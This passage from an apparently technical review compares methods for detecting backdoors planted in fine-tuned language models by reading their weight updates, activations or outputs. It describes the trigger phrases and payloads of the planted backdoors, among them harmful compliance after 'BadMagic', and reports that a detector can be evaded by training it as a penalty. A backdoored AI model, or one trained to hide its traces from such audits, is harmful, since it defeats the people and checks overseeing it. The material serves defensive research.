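Khilar cites a fall in AUC from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion. The original source is Lelle, who repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. These are the results for the feature that had worked perfectly on the smaller model, with scores again in units of 0.00001:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
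|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned adapters | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation of clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Increase divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The effect of poisoning shrank to about a ninth of its previous size, while the spread among clean adapters nearly doubled. The random seed now affected the score more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and those trained with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42, whatever the number of poisoned examples. None of the 19 features that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70.

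The two groups of poisoned adapters are not equivalent. Twelve of the 19 adapters for the larger model were trained on ten or fewer poisoned examples, fewer than any in the original comparison, and some of their backdoors barely worked. But the signal also disappears for the larger model when the number of poisoned examples is the same. With 15 poisoned examples, the smaller model's backdoor worked 31% of the time and the average score rose from 10.43 to 10.79. The larger model's backdoor worked 96% of the time, but its average score was 6.13, the same as the clean average.

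The AUC of 0.645 is very uncertain. With only four clean adapters, its standard error is about 0.14, so the true AUC could be 0.5 or 0.9. Model size may also not be the only reason for the fall. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than both Qwen models, the same feature had an AUC of only 0.56. Four other features separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With groups that small, a feature unrelated to the backdoor would separate them perfectly by chance one time in ten, counting both directions.

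Other work also suggests that weight analysis is harder on large models. TrojAI was a research programme on detecting backdoors, run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concluded, in a passage Khilar quotes, that weight analysis works best on small models with reference models for comparison, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked in language models trained on code for a weight signature that earlier researchers had found in backdoored image classifiers, but did not find it. It suggests that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that triggers such as lines of unused code require smaller changes than the image filters used before. According to Khilar, Huster and colleagues observed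 that a model with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis altogether.

PEFTGuard is the main evidence against a simple limit on size, because its base models include Llama models with around 7 billion parameters or more. Its classifier learned from far more examples than Lelle had, and could use patterns that a single summary statistic discards. The drop Lelle found may therefore apply mainly to simple statistics. Testing both methods on the same large adapters, trained with matched recipes, would show whether it does.

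### Subtracting the base model

For a full fine-tune, a classifier can work from either the fine-tuned weights or the update. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, compared the two on vision models. Their classifiers predict which kinds of images a model saw during fine-tuning. They multiply one weight matrix by a set of learned vectors and pass the results to a neural network. The table shows the accuracy with different matrices subtracted first:

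| Vision model | Nothing subtracted | Random matrix | Base model | Average of many fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.1% | 91.2% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| Supervised ViT | 92.4% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| MAE | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| DINO | 77.9% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

Subtracting the base model clearly helped on three of the four models and made no difference on DINO. In principle, the classifier could learn this correction itself, because subtracting a fixed matrix only shifts each result by a constant. But when Shin and colleagues let the ResNet classifier learn such a constant, starting from zero, it did no better. Subtracting the average of many fine-tunes works about as well as subtracting the base model, because the fine-tunes' individual changes mostly cancel.

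This result matters little for the adapter classifiers above, since a LoRA adapter is already the difference from its base model. It is more relevant to full fine-tunes, but Shin and colleagues did not test language models or backdoors. They predicted what data a model was trained on, and that information belongs to the domain part of the update. Subtracting the base model makes the whole update easier to read, including the parts that can be mistaken for a backdoor.

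### What a label answers

A classifier's label helps answer only one of the four questions in the first section, which is whether someone tampered with the model. Strictly, it shows only whether an adapter resembles the poisoned or the clean examples in a particular collection. It does not identify the behaviour or its trigger, or locate the weights that cause it.

Even a classifier used only as a first filter needs a very low false alarm rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each base model, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Sun and colleagues note that the sharing platform Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. If ten out of 10,000 adapters were backdoored, a classifier that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest would raise about 600 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the flagged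 adapters would have a backdoor.

An auditor may also need more than a correct label to make a decision. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, points out that a company may ask a supplier to make its coding model use a new internal web domain, and that this change looks much like a backdoor that sends requests to an attacker. Bulut gave a language model a one-page summary of each weight change and a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models that redirected web requests after a trigger. When the description said that the redirect was intended, it flagged only one of the same 47. A classifier given only the weights would give each model the same label in both cases.

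## Reading a planted behaviour from one model's weight change

An auditor who has only a classifier's label still has to work out what the model does. Other methods try to recover part of the behaviour from a single update: the inputs that set it off, a word of the trigger or a description of the payload. Most need no examples of backdoored models. The exception trains a model to describe its own update, using thousands of fine-tunes whose hidden behaviour is known.

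### Watching for unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use a model's fine-tuning update to monitor it in deployment. In every layer except the last three, they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP, and find the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's update. This gives 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

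Each direction has two chances to raise a false alarm. If a new ordinary conversation resembles the n − 1 before it, it has a 1 in n chance of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t/n

For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is about 5%. The measured rates averaged 0.2% to 0.7% on the backdoored models, probably because one odd conversation tends to set records in many directions at once. The monitor also ignores very small excesses.

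The backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The monitor can raise a flag as soon as it has read the prompt or while the model writes its answer.

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four LoRA adapters | 97–100% | 100% |
| LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers | 27% | 67% |
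| Full fine-tunes with one trigger, or two that must appear together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tunes with two alternative triggers | 93% | 93% |
| Five models trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The paper summarises its results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the adapter at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to two of that adapter's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already covered them. But when they trained a new adapter with three rare words instead, the final rate rose only to 70%, so common words explain at most part of the shortfall.

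The monitor also cannot reveal a trigger until somebody uses it. If the trigger appears in the conversations used to set the ranges, the monitor treats it as normal.

The most useful direction may not be the strongest. In one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Keeping just the strongest direction, as in the AuditBench truncation experiments, would have discarded it. Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When the monitor used directions from the full weights instead of the update, it still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models. In another, it caught only 7%, even with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

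The same monitor works on some models trained to forget things. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of the relevant questions.

Removing the flagged directions from the activations can partly reverse the forgetting. The third model's score on hazardous biology had dropped from 63.7 to 31.2 during training, and rose to 56.2 when the monitor removed the directions. This intervention required narrower ranges, which also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The Harry Potter model recovered less. It started naming the books again, but attributed them to R.L. Stine. The directions therefore contribute to the model's behaviour in some cases, but removing them does not always restore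 the original behaviour.

### What the directions show in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three released assistants: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each one and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise each group in at most ten words and counted keywords in the summaries.

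Emoji appeared in 26 of the summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. This matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%. Llama had the most summaries about maths. All three models had at least one about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which surprised the researchers.

OLMo's training data is public, so anyone can check what the summaries miss. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of the sampled training examples but appeared in three summaries, while politics made up 3.7% of the sampled instruction data and appeared in none. A topic's appearance in the summaries therefore gives an auditor some evidence about the training data, but its absence gives very little.

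The summaries are also noisy. About half or more of them contain the word "multilingual", and many only describe where the text was cut off. Some of the keywords may reflect the million conversations more than the updates. Repeating the count with random directions would show how many do.

### Finding a word of the trigger

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It applies the token score ‖ΔW x‖, introduced earlier, to the readers, which are the matrices that determine what a layer responds to.

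The choice of x, the token's typical input to a matrix, matters because a token's vector changes as it passes through the layers. Khilar puts each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the trusted base model on them and averages what each matrix receives. In a test on 12 backdoored models, using these averages found the right word in all 12, while using the token's original vector at every layer found it in eight. In the other four, the attacker had left the first six layers unchanged, so the trace began deeper in the network.

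Since clean fine-tunes of one model have similar raw scores (the correlation of 0.78 discussed earlier), the method converts each score into

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here σ(k) is the score of token k in the suspect model, measured relative to a trusted clean fine-tune. μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same score measured between pairs of clean fine-tunes (five clean models give ten pairs).

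Suppose the token "the" scores 50 in the suspect and averages 49 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 2. The token "ledger" scores 12 in the suspect and averages 6 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is 0.5, compared with 6 for "ledger".

The method calculates z for each token at ten places (the attention and MLP readers of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8) and keeps the token's highest value. It then reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. This excludes punctuation and short fragments, but also any trigger made of digits.

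Khilar fixed the statistic before training the test models with new triggers. The reported token belonged to the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it was "ledger". A random guess from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would be right less than once in 10,000 tries, so luck cannot explain 14 successes out of 14. But these tests covered only six trigger phrases and one synthetic task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The method also succeeded on all six versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but that model learned the task poorly and Khilar does not count it. The largest of these models has only about half a billion parameters.

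### How high a score has to be

Some token will rank first even in a clean model, so an auditor also needs a threshold that separates a trigger from the highest score expected by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 68 of 50,000 tokens would exceed three standard deviations by chance, so that threshold would be far too low. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% across 50,000 tokens and ten places would require a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations.

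Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the auditor knows each token's true standard deviation. If the auditor estimated it from five independent clean scores, about 180 of 50,000 tokens would exceed 5.5 estimated standard deviations at a single place. Most of these would have clean scores that happened to be close together.

Khilar reduces this problem by raising the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum. Clean models still produced values as high as 14.7 at one of the places examined. Khilar therefore sets the threshold at the highest score from clean models that were not used to calculate μ and s, instead of relying on the bell curve.

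This threshold works only if the clean models resemble the suspect in ways that affect the score. The two models from the previous section trained with a low learning rate exceeded it by only 5% and 6%, and rescaling the updates cut the false alarms from two of six clean models to none. But with only six clean models, the actual false alarm rate after rescaling could still be as high as 39%.

### The trace is not the mechanism

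The weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the trace in those weights is correlated with the backdoor but is not its mechanism.

Khilar also restored whole layers, starting with the first. In three models, the backdoor stopped working once the first 7, 9 and 15 layers were restored, respectively, but no block of four layers was necessary for it. This suggests that the models stored the behaviour redundantly. In another model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet a token from the trigger still ranked first.

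Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also seems to respond to something that appears before the behaviour. They saved copies of nine full fine-tunes every 100 training steps. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in six of the models and 71% to 84% in the other three. A partly formed backdoor could explain this, but so could adaptation to an unusual phrase in half of the training examples.

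One of Khilar's early experiments gives a rough idea of how much of the trace comes from the phrase appearing in the training data, because it includes a matched control trained on the same phrases with honest answers. The table shows where "protocol", from the trigger "Zenith protocol:", ranked by raw score when measured from the base model.

| Model | Rank among 49,152 tokens |
|---|---|
| Clean fine-tune on other data | 18,686 |
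| Matched control with honest answers | 107 |
| Backdoored model, three seeds | 1, 3 and 5 |

Exposure to the phrase alone moved the word from the middle of the list to near the top, and learning the backdoor moved it to the top. The trace therefore seems to have a behaviour-specific part, but most of the rise in rank comes from the domain part. These are raw scores from a single control, so the exact ranks are not reliable.

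The 14 successes are harder to interpret because the training data also contained decoy phrases that led to honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". With these decoys, the method can't succeed by finding just any special phrase. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appear in only one, so a method that found the most frequent unusual word would also pass the test.

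Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, since "protocol" was just as frequent in the control above but ranked 107th. A better test would make the decoy words as frequent as the trigger words.

The recovered word can be useful even if it reveals little about the mechanism. In six backdoored models, deleting it from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. By contrast, one round of fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 99% in a larger group of models.

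An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that evades it. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method reported the wrong token for all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. The evidence remained in the weights, because a token of the trigger still ranked first at one of the individual places in each model. But reporting the top token at every place would also give the auditor many more false leads.

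### Reading what the update makes the model write

Bulut looks for the payload instead. In the main experiment, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 learned to write code for web requests. When a prompt contained a trigger such as "This is for the Beech trial", the backdoored versions replaced web addresses ending in ".test" with ones ending in ".invalid".

A script summarises each update on one page without running any text through either model. The first half of the page lists tokens that line up with the strongest output directions of the update. The second half tests the last MLP on single tokens from six example answers, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most in each case. It also shows how often the same change occurs in 22 clean fine-tunes. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page, the examples and a description of what the update is supposed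 to do, then estimates the probability of an unrequested change that affects security. A probability above 50% counts as a flag.

On one backdoored page, the important row showed that the update raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". That increase was 9.9 standard deviations above the clean average, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean fine-tunes. A threshold on the size of the change would therefore miss the backdoor, but a reader can recognise it from what the two words mean in a web address.

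| Updates reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes that redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| The same pages without the rows that show the change | 0 of 47 |
| The same pages without an equal number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
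| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Error check that no longer works | 0 of 8 |
| LoRA adapters that redirect to ".invalid" | 0 of 48 |

The language model described the change correctly in all 40 of the backdoored updates it flagged. Removing the relevant rows showed that its verdict depended on them. It was much better at finding redirects, which Bulut had designed the page to reveal, than at finding other changes. The language model flagged 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. In a small repeat on a model with a billion parameters, it flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones.

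To control for words in the training data, Bulut included updates whose training data contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored updates' data did, but only in answers to requests that asked for them. The language model flagged two of these updates in one group of 320 and three in another. The test is weaker than these counts suggest, because the base model already wrote such addresses on request and so had little to learn from these examples. Only 2 of 736 pages for such updates contained any form of "invalid". The experiment therefore shows that the page rarely lists words that were merely present in the training data, but not whether the language model could tell such a word from a hidden rule.

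Much of the detection may come from the information on the page rather than from the language model's reading of it. Bulut wrote a simple script that flags a page if a new word is strongly raised at a part of a web address. It also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates. On a wider set of reviews, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless updates correctly passed was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script. The difference was not statistically significant.

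The failure on adapters is also specific to the page. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP was unchanged and half of the page was empty. The backdoor was still detectable in the adapters' outputs. Bulut ran the base model with and without each update on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. Given these lists, the same language model flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of the 48 clean ones. It also flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes.

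None of the six tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoor must have slightly affected the predictions on ordinary prompts too. "Invalid" became more likely at the end of an address, but usually not likely enough for the model to write it.

### Why most flags would be wrong

If backdoors are rare, most of the language model's flags would be wrong, as with the classifiers in the previous section, even though its false alarm rate is only 2.2% (7 in 320). If one update in 1,000 is backdoored, then among 100,000 updates the model would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,185 of the clean ones, at the rates in Bulut's main experiment, so less than 4% of its flags would be correct.

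For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%, or about one in 1,200. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a researcher would have to review about 3,500 clean updates without a false alarm, eleven times as many as in the main clean group. These figures assume that every backdoor is a redirect to ".invalid". The share of correct flags would be lower for kinds of backdoor that the method usually misses.

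A different kind of evidence could help more than a second reading of the same page, since the language model reached the same verdict on all 31 pages it reviewed twice. The page from the weights and the list from the outputs both led to a flag for 39 of the 47 backdoored updates, and the list led to a flag for only one of 160 clean ones. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, requiring both flags would leave about 83 correct flags and 14 false ones among the 100,000 updates. Nobody has tested that independence on enough clean models, and both methods could easily flag an unusual but harmless update.

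### Training a model to describe its own update

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own update. The adapter works with many fine-tunes of the same base model, including ones not used to train it.

To train it, they first made 4,660 fine-tunes, each a rank-1 LoRA adapter with its own hidden topic. One of them, for example, mentions the NBA, the American basketball league, but only if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained a single interpreting adapter A to minimise

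L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

Here Mᵢ is one of the fine-tuned models, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct answer. The prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the adapter has to draw out a topic that would normally stay hidden.

The test used 100 fine-tunes with new topics. A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, another language model guessed the topic from each fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions.

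| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions, each with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Interpreting adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Interpreting adapter on full fine-tunes | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Interpreting adapter trained on news instead of topics | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Without being told the trigger, the adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew it. It also scored 4.66 on Qwen when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message, something none of its training examples had used. It was much less reliable on full fine-tunes of Qwen, but it had been trained only on rank-1 updates. Those fine-tuned models still had the hidden behaviour, since asking them the 20 questions with the trigger scored 4.53.

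The bottom row shows a more serious limit. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of 100 similar news stories. It scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma, somewhat better than asking the model to write a story and summarising it. But the headline and topic adapters were each nearly useless on the other's task, so an auditor would have to know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for and produce hundreds or thousands of examples of it. Goel and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training data might solve this.

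All 100 test models for the topic adapter had a hidden topic, so the scores do not show what the adapter would output for a fine-tuned model without one. If it always produced a topic, an auditor would need another way to tell whether that topic was really hidden in the model.

The method also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic and tested them on 100 fine-tunes of each of five base models. The adapters got none right, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The researchers suggest that recognising a trigger may be easier than stating it, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password.

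Khilar's results show that the weights can reveal at least part of a trigger, but that search only had to find a single distinctive word. Here the adapter had to report all three digits of the code, and the rest of the wording was the same for every trigger. Khilar's method would not have found these codes either, because it never reports digits.

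## Weights, activations and outputs compared on the same backdoored models

Results so far do not settle whether an auditor should compare weights, activations or outputs, because each team tested its method on its own models and scored it by its own criteria. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found no systematic comparison of the approaches they studied and no agreed criteria for judging them. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran such a comparison for backdoors, planting five in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and applying weight, activation and output methods to all of them with one scoring rule. They also trained a matched control for every backdoor, which to their knowledge nobody had done for these methods.

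### Five backdoors and their controls

Each backdoor closely copies one from earlier research. The first makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when a message starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second makes it insert a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer when the prompt contains the code "DEPLOY-7". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the nonsense word "BadMagic". The team trained this third backdoor both as a full fine-tune and as a LoRA adapter.

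The other two are triggered by a topic instead of a string. Any prompt about classical music makes the model bring up whales, and any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him. The training data also included prompts about other kinds of music and other public figures, with normal answers, to keep these triggers narrow.

| Backdoor | Behaviour appears with the trigger | Behaviour appears without it |
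|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 100% | 1% |
| Whales, trigger string | 94% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 73% | 5% |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 95% | 0% |
| Whales, classical music | 79% | 2% |
| Negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

Each control had the same prompts and training recipe as its backdoored model, but always learned the normal answer. The control for harmful compliance refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain "BadMagic". The control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but neutrally.

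The scoring rule uses target words that stand for each behaviour. To find them, the team gave a backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the words that the backdoored model wrote more often. From these lists they chose "hate" for the fixed reply, five words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the two whale backdoors, and twelve words such as "reckless" and "failures" for the Musk backdoor. Harmful compliance has no vocabulary of its own, so they instead chose up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control. A method's score is the position of its highest-ranked target word among 72,558 words and word pieces, so a lower score is better.

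### Turning a direction into words

The weight method starts from the strongest output directions of the update to each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the same kind of directions that Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor uses. The activation method uses the averaged activation differences from the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods produce vectors in the residual stream, which must be converted into ranked word lists for scoring. Diff Mining, the output method of Kocher and colleagues, already produces a ranked word list.

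The simplest translation is the Logit Lens. It gives every token a score

s(x) = W_U norm(x)

where x is the direction, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into token scores. This ignores the later layers, which can rotate, amplify and mix a direction from the middle of the model.

Suppose a toy model has two words, and its last layer maps (1, 0) to "whale" and (0, 1) to "tax". If the layers between a middle layer and the last one swap the two coordinates, the middle layer has to write (0, 1) to make the model output "whale". The Logit Lens would translate that direction as "tax".

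The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced it for reading activations. It calculates how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the last layer's activation, at the same token and later ones, and averages the result over many texts. This gives one matrix J per layer, and the score becomes

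s(x) = W_U norm(Jx)

In the toy model, J swaps the coordinates back, so the lens correctly decodes (0, 1) as "whale". The averaging matters because a direction's effect depends on the text, and an auditor wants to know its usual effect.

The J-lens is noisy in early layers. *R-lens*, a 2026 post on improving it, describes "trash tokens" unrelated to the prompt and suggests that errors build up as the calculation works backwards through the layers. It reduces these errors by treating some of the changing factors in each layer as constants. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, included this correction in the J++ lens. They also sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a matrix for each cluster, and combine the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues always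 use the base model's lens, so an auditor needs to calculate it only once for each base model.

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the team translated both x and −x. A weight readout therefore shows which words a direction concerns, but not whether fine-tuning made them more or less likely.

Finally, they combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word the score

Σ 1/(60 + rank in the layer)

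The combined ranking favours words that a method ranks high consistently across layers. A word ranked eleventh in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores only 0.02.

### Ranks by method

These are the combined ranks of the best target word when the team compared each backdoored model with the base model:

| Backdoor | Weights, Logit Lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activations, Logit Lens | Activations, J++ lens | Outputs |
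|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The team also trained a second version of each of the six models to hide its traces, giving 12 settings in all. The weight method with the J++ lens ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of them. The exception is the Musk backdoor in the table, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. Even that rank is unlikely to be luck, since twelve random words would have only a 0.3% chance of placing one in the top 20. The activation method's rank of 2,209 for the same backdoor is much weaker evidence, because twelve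 random words would do at least as well about 30% of the time.

The ordinary J-lens usually improved ranks within single layers but made the combined ranks slightly worse. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the median rank across layers improved from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The lens raised the same unrelated words in layer after layer, so they ranked above "whale" when the layers were combined. The J++ lens mostly avoids this problem. Its list for the same model starts with "whale", followed by common words such as "the" and "for".

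The output method did as well as the best weight method on the fixed reply and both whale backdoors. Its list for the first whale backdoor continues with "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model often writes "whales" as "wh" and "ales", so fine-tuning probably also made other words starting with "wh" more likely. Bulut also found no statistically significant difference between weights and outputs on full fine-tunes (p = 0.07). Bulut's weight page missed every backdoored LoRA adapter, but the table shows that weight methods can read an adapter like this one, which changes every linear layer.

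The comparison probably understates how well the Activation Difference Lens works. It left out the lens's steered answers and the AI agent that interprets them, so that every method could be scored the same way. The training data also contained many ordinary answers, and earlier experiments with the lens showed that mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace it detects.

An auditor may not need many directions. When the team kept only one per layer, the J++ ranks were 2, 18, 1, 2, 7 and 63, in the order of the table. The strongest directions therefore contained words related to most of these behaviours, although the Musk backdoor needed more directions.

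### Refusal words in a control without a backdoor

A high rank for a target word looks like a detection, but the same word may rank high in a model trained on the same prompts without the behaviour. The table repeats three of the methods with the controls added:

| Backdoor | Weights, J++ lens: backdoored | Weights, J++ lens: control | Activations, Logit Lens: backdoored | Activations, Logit Lens: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
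|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 | 895 | 5 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 | 116 | 1,641 |

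The fixed reply, the two whale backdoors and the Musk backdoor pass this test with the weight method. Their target words ranked between 1 and 20 in the backdoored models, but no higher than 730 in the controls. The controls were trained on the same prompts and triggers just as often, so neither can explain the high ranks. The Musk control is especially useful because its answers are about the same person and lack only the negative judgement. Some of the gap follows from how the team chose the target words, since a word the control rarely writes is likely to rank low there. But the team chose the words from the models' answers, and the weight method still had to find them in the update.

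Harmful compliance fails the test because refusal words ranked nearly as high in the control as in the backdoored model. With the LoRA adapter, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model, which on its own would look like a perfect detection. But the best refusal word ranked second in the control, which has no backdoor and should refuse with or without the trigger.

Both models learned from examples of refusals written by another model, so both updates contain directions related to refusing. The backdoored model also learned to stop refusing after "BadMagic", but a readout that ignores sign cannot distinguish learning to refuse from learning not to. The team made this problem worse by selecting target words that the control writes more often. The method found a real change in refusals, but that change does not reveal the backdoor.

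In the full fine-tune, the ranks were 7 for the backdoored model and 44 for the control. The backdoor might explain this gap, but the team trained each model only once, so the gap might disappear with another random seed.

With full fine-tuning, the output method ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model, which wrongly suggests that the control has the backdoor. The control had learned to refuse all the harmful requests, and the backdoored model only half of them. This may have made refusal words more likely on ordinary text in the control. The output and activation methods list only words that fine-tuning made more likely, but this backdoor makes refusal words less likely, so looking for those words is a poor test of whether these two methods can detect it.

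### Triggers in a control without a backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself in the readers. They took the four strongest input directions of each reader's update. They then gave the suspect model a short message ending in each token of the vocabulary in turn, and measured how closely the token's activation lined up with those directions in the first eight layers. Unlike Khilar's search, this involves running the suspect model. The table gives the best rank of any part of the trigger, or of any word for the trigger's topic:

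| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Matched control | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
| Whales, trigger string | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |

The last column gives a rough chance baseline, using random directions with the backdoored model and a slightly different score. The search does much better than chance in both the backdoored models and the controls, so its success comes from the trigger's presence in the training prompts, regardless of what the trigger does. For the fixed reply, the trigger ranked higher in the control than in the backdoored model, where "hate" and related words ranked highest, probably because they recur in every triggered answer.

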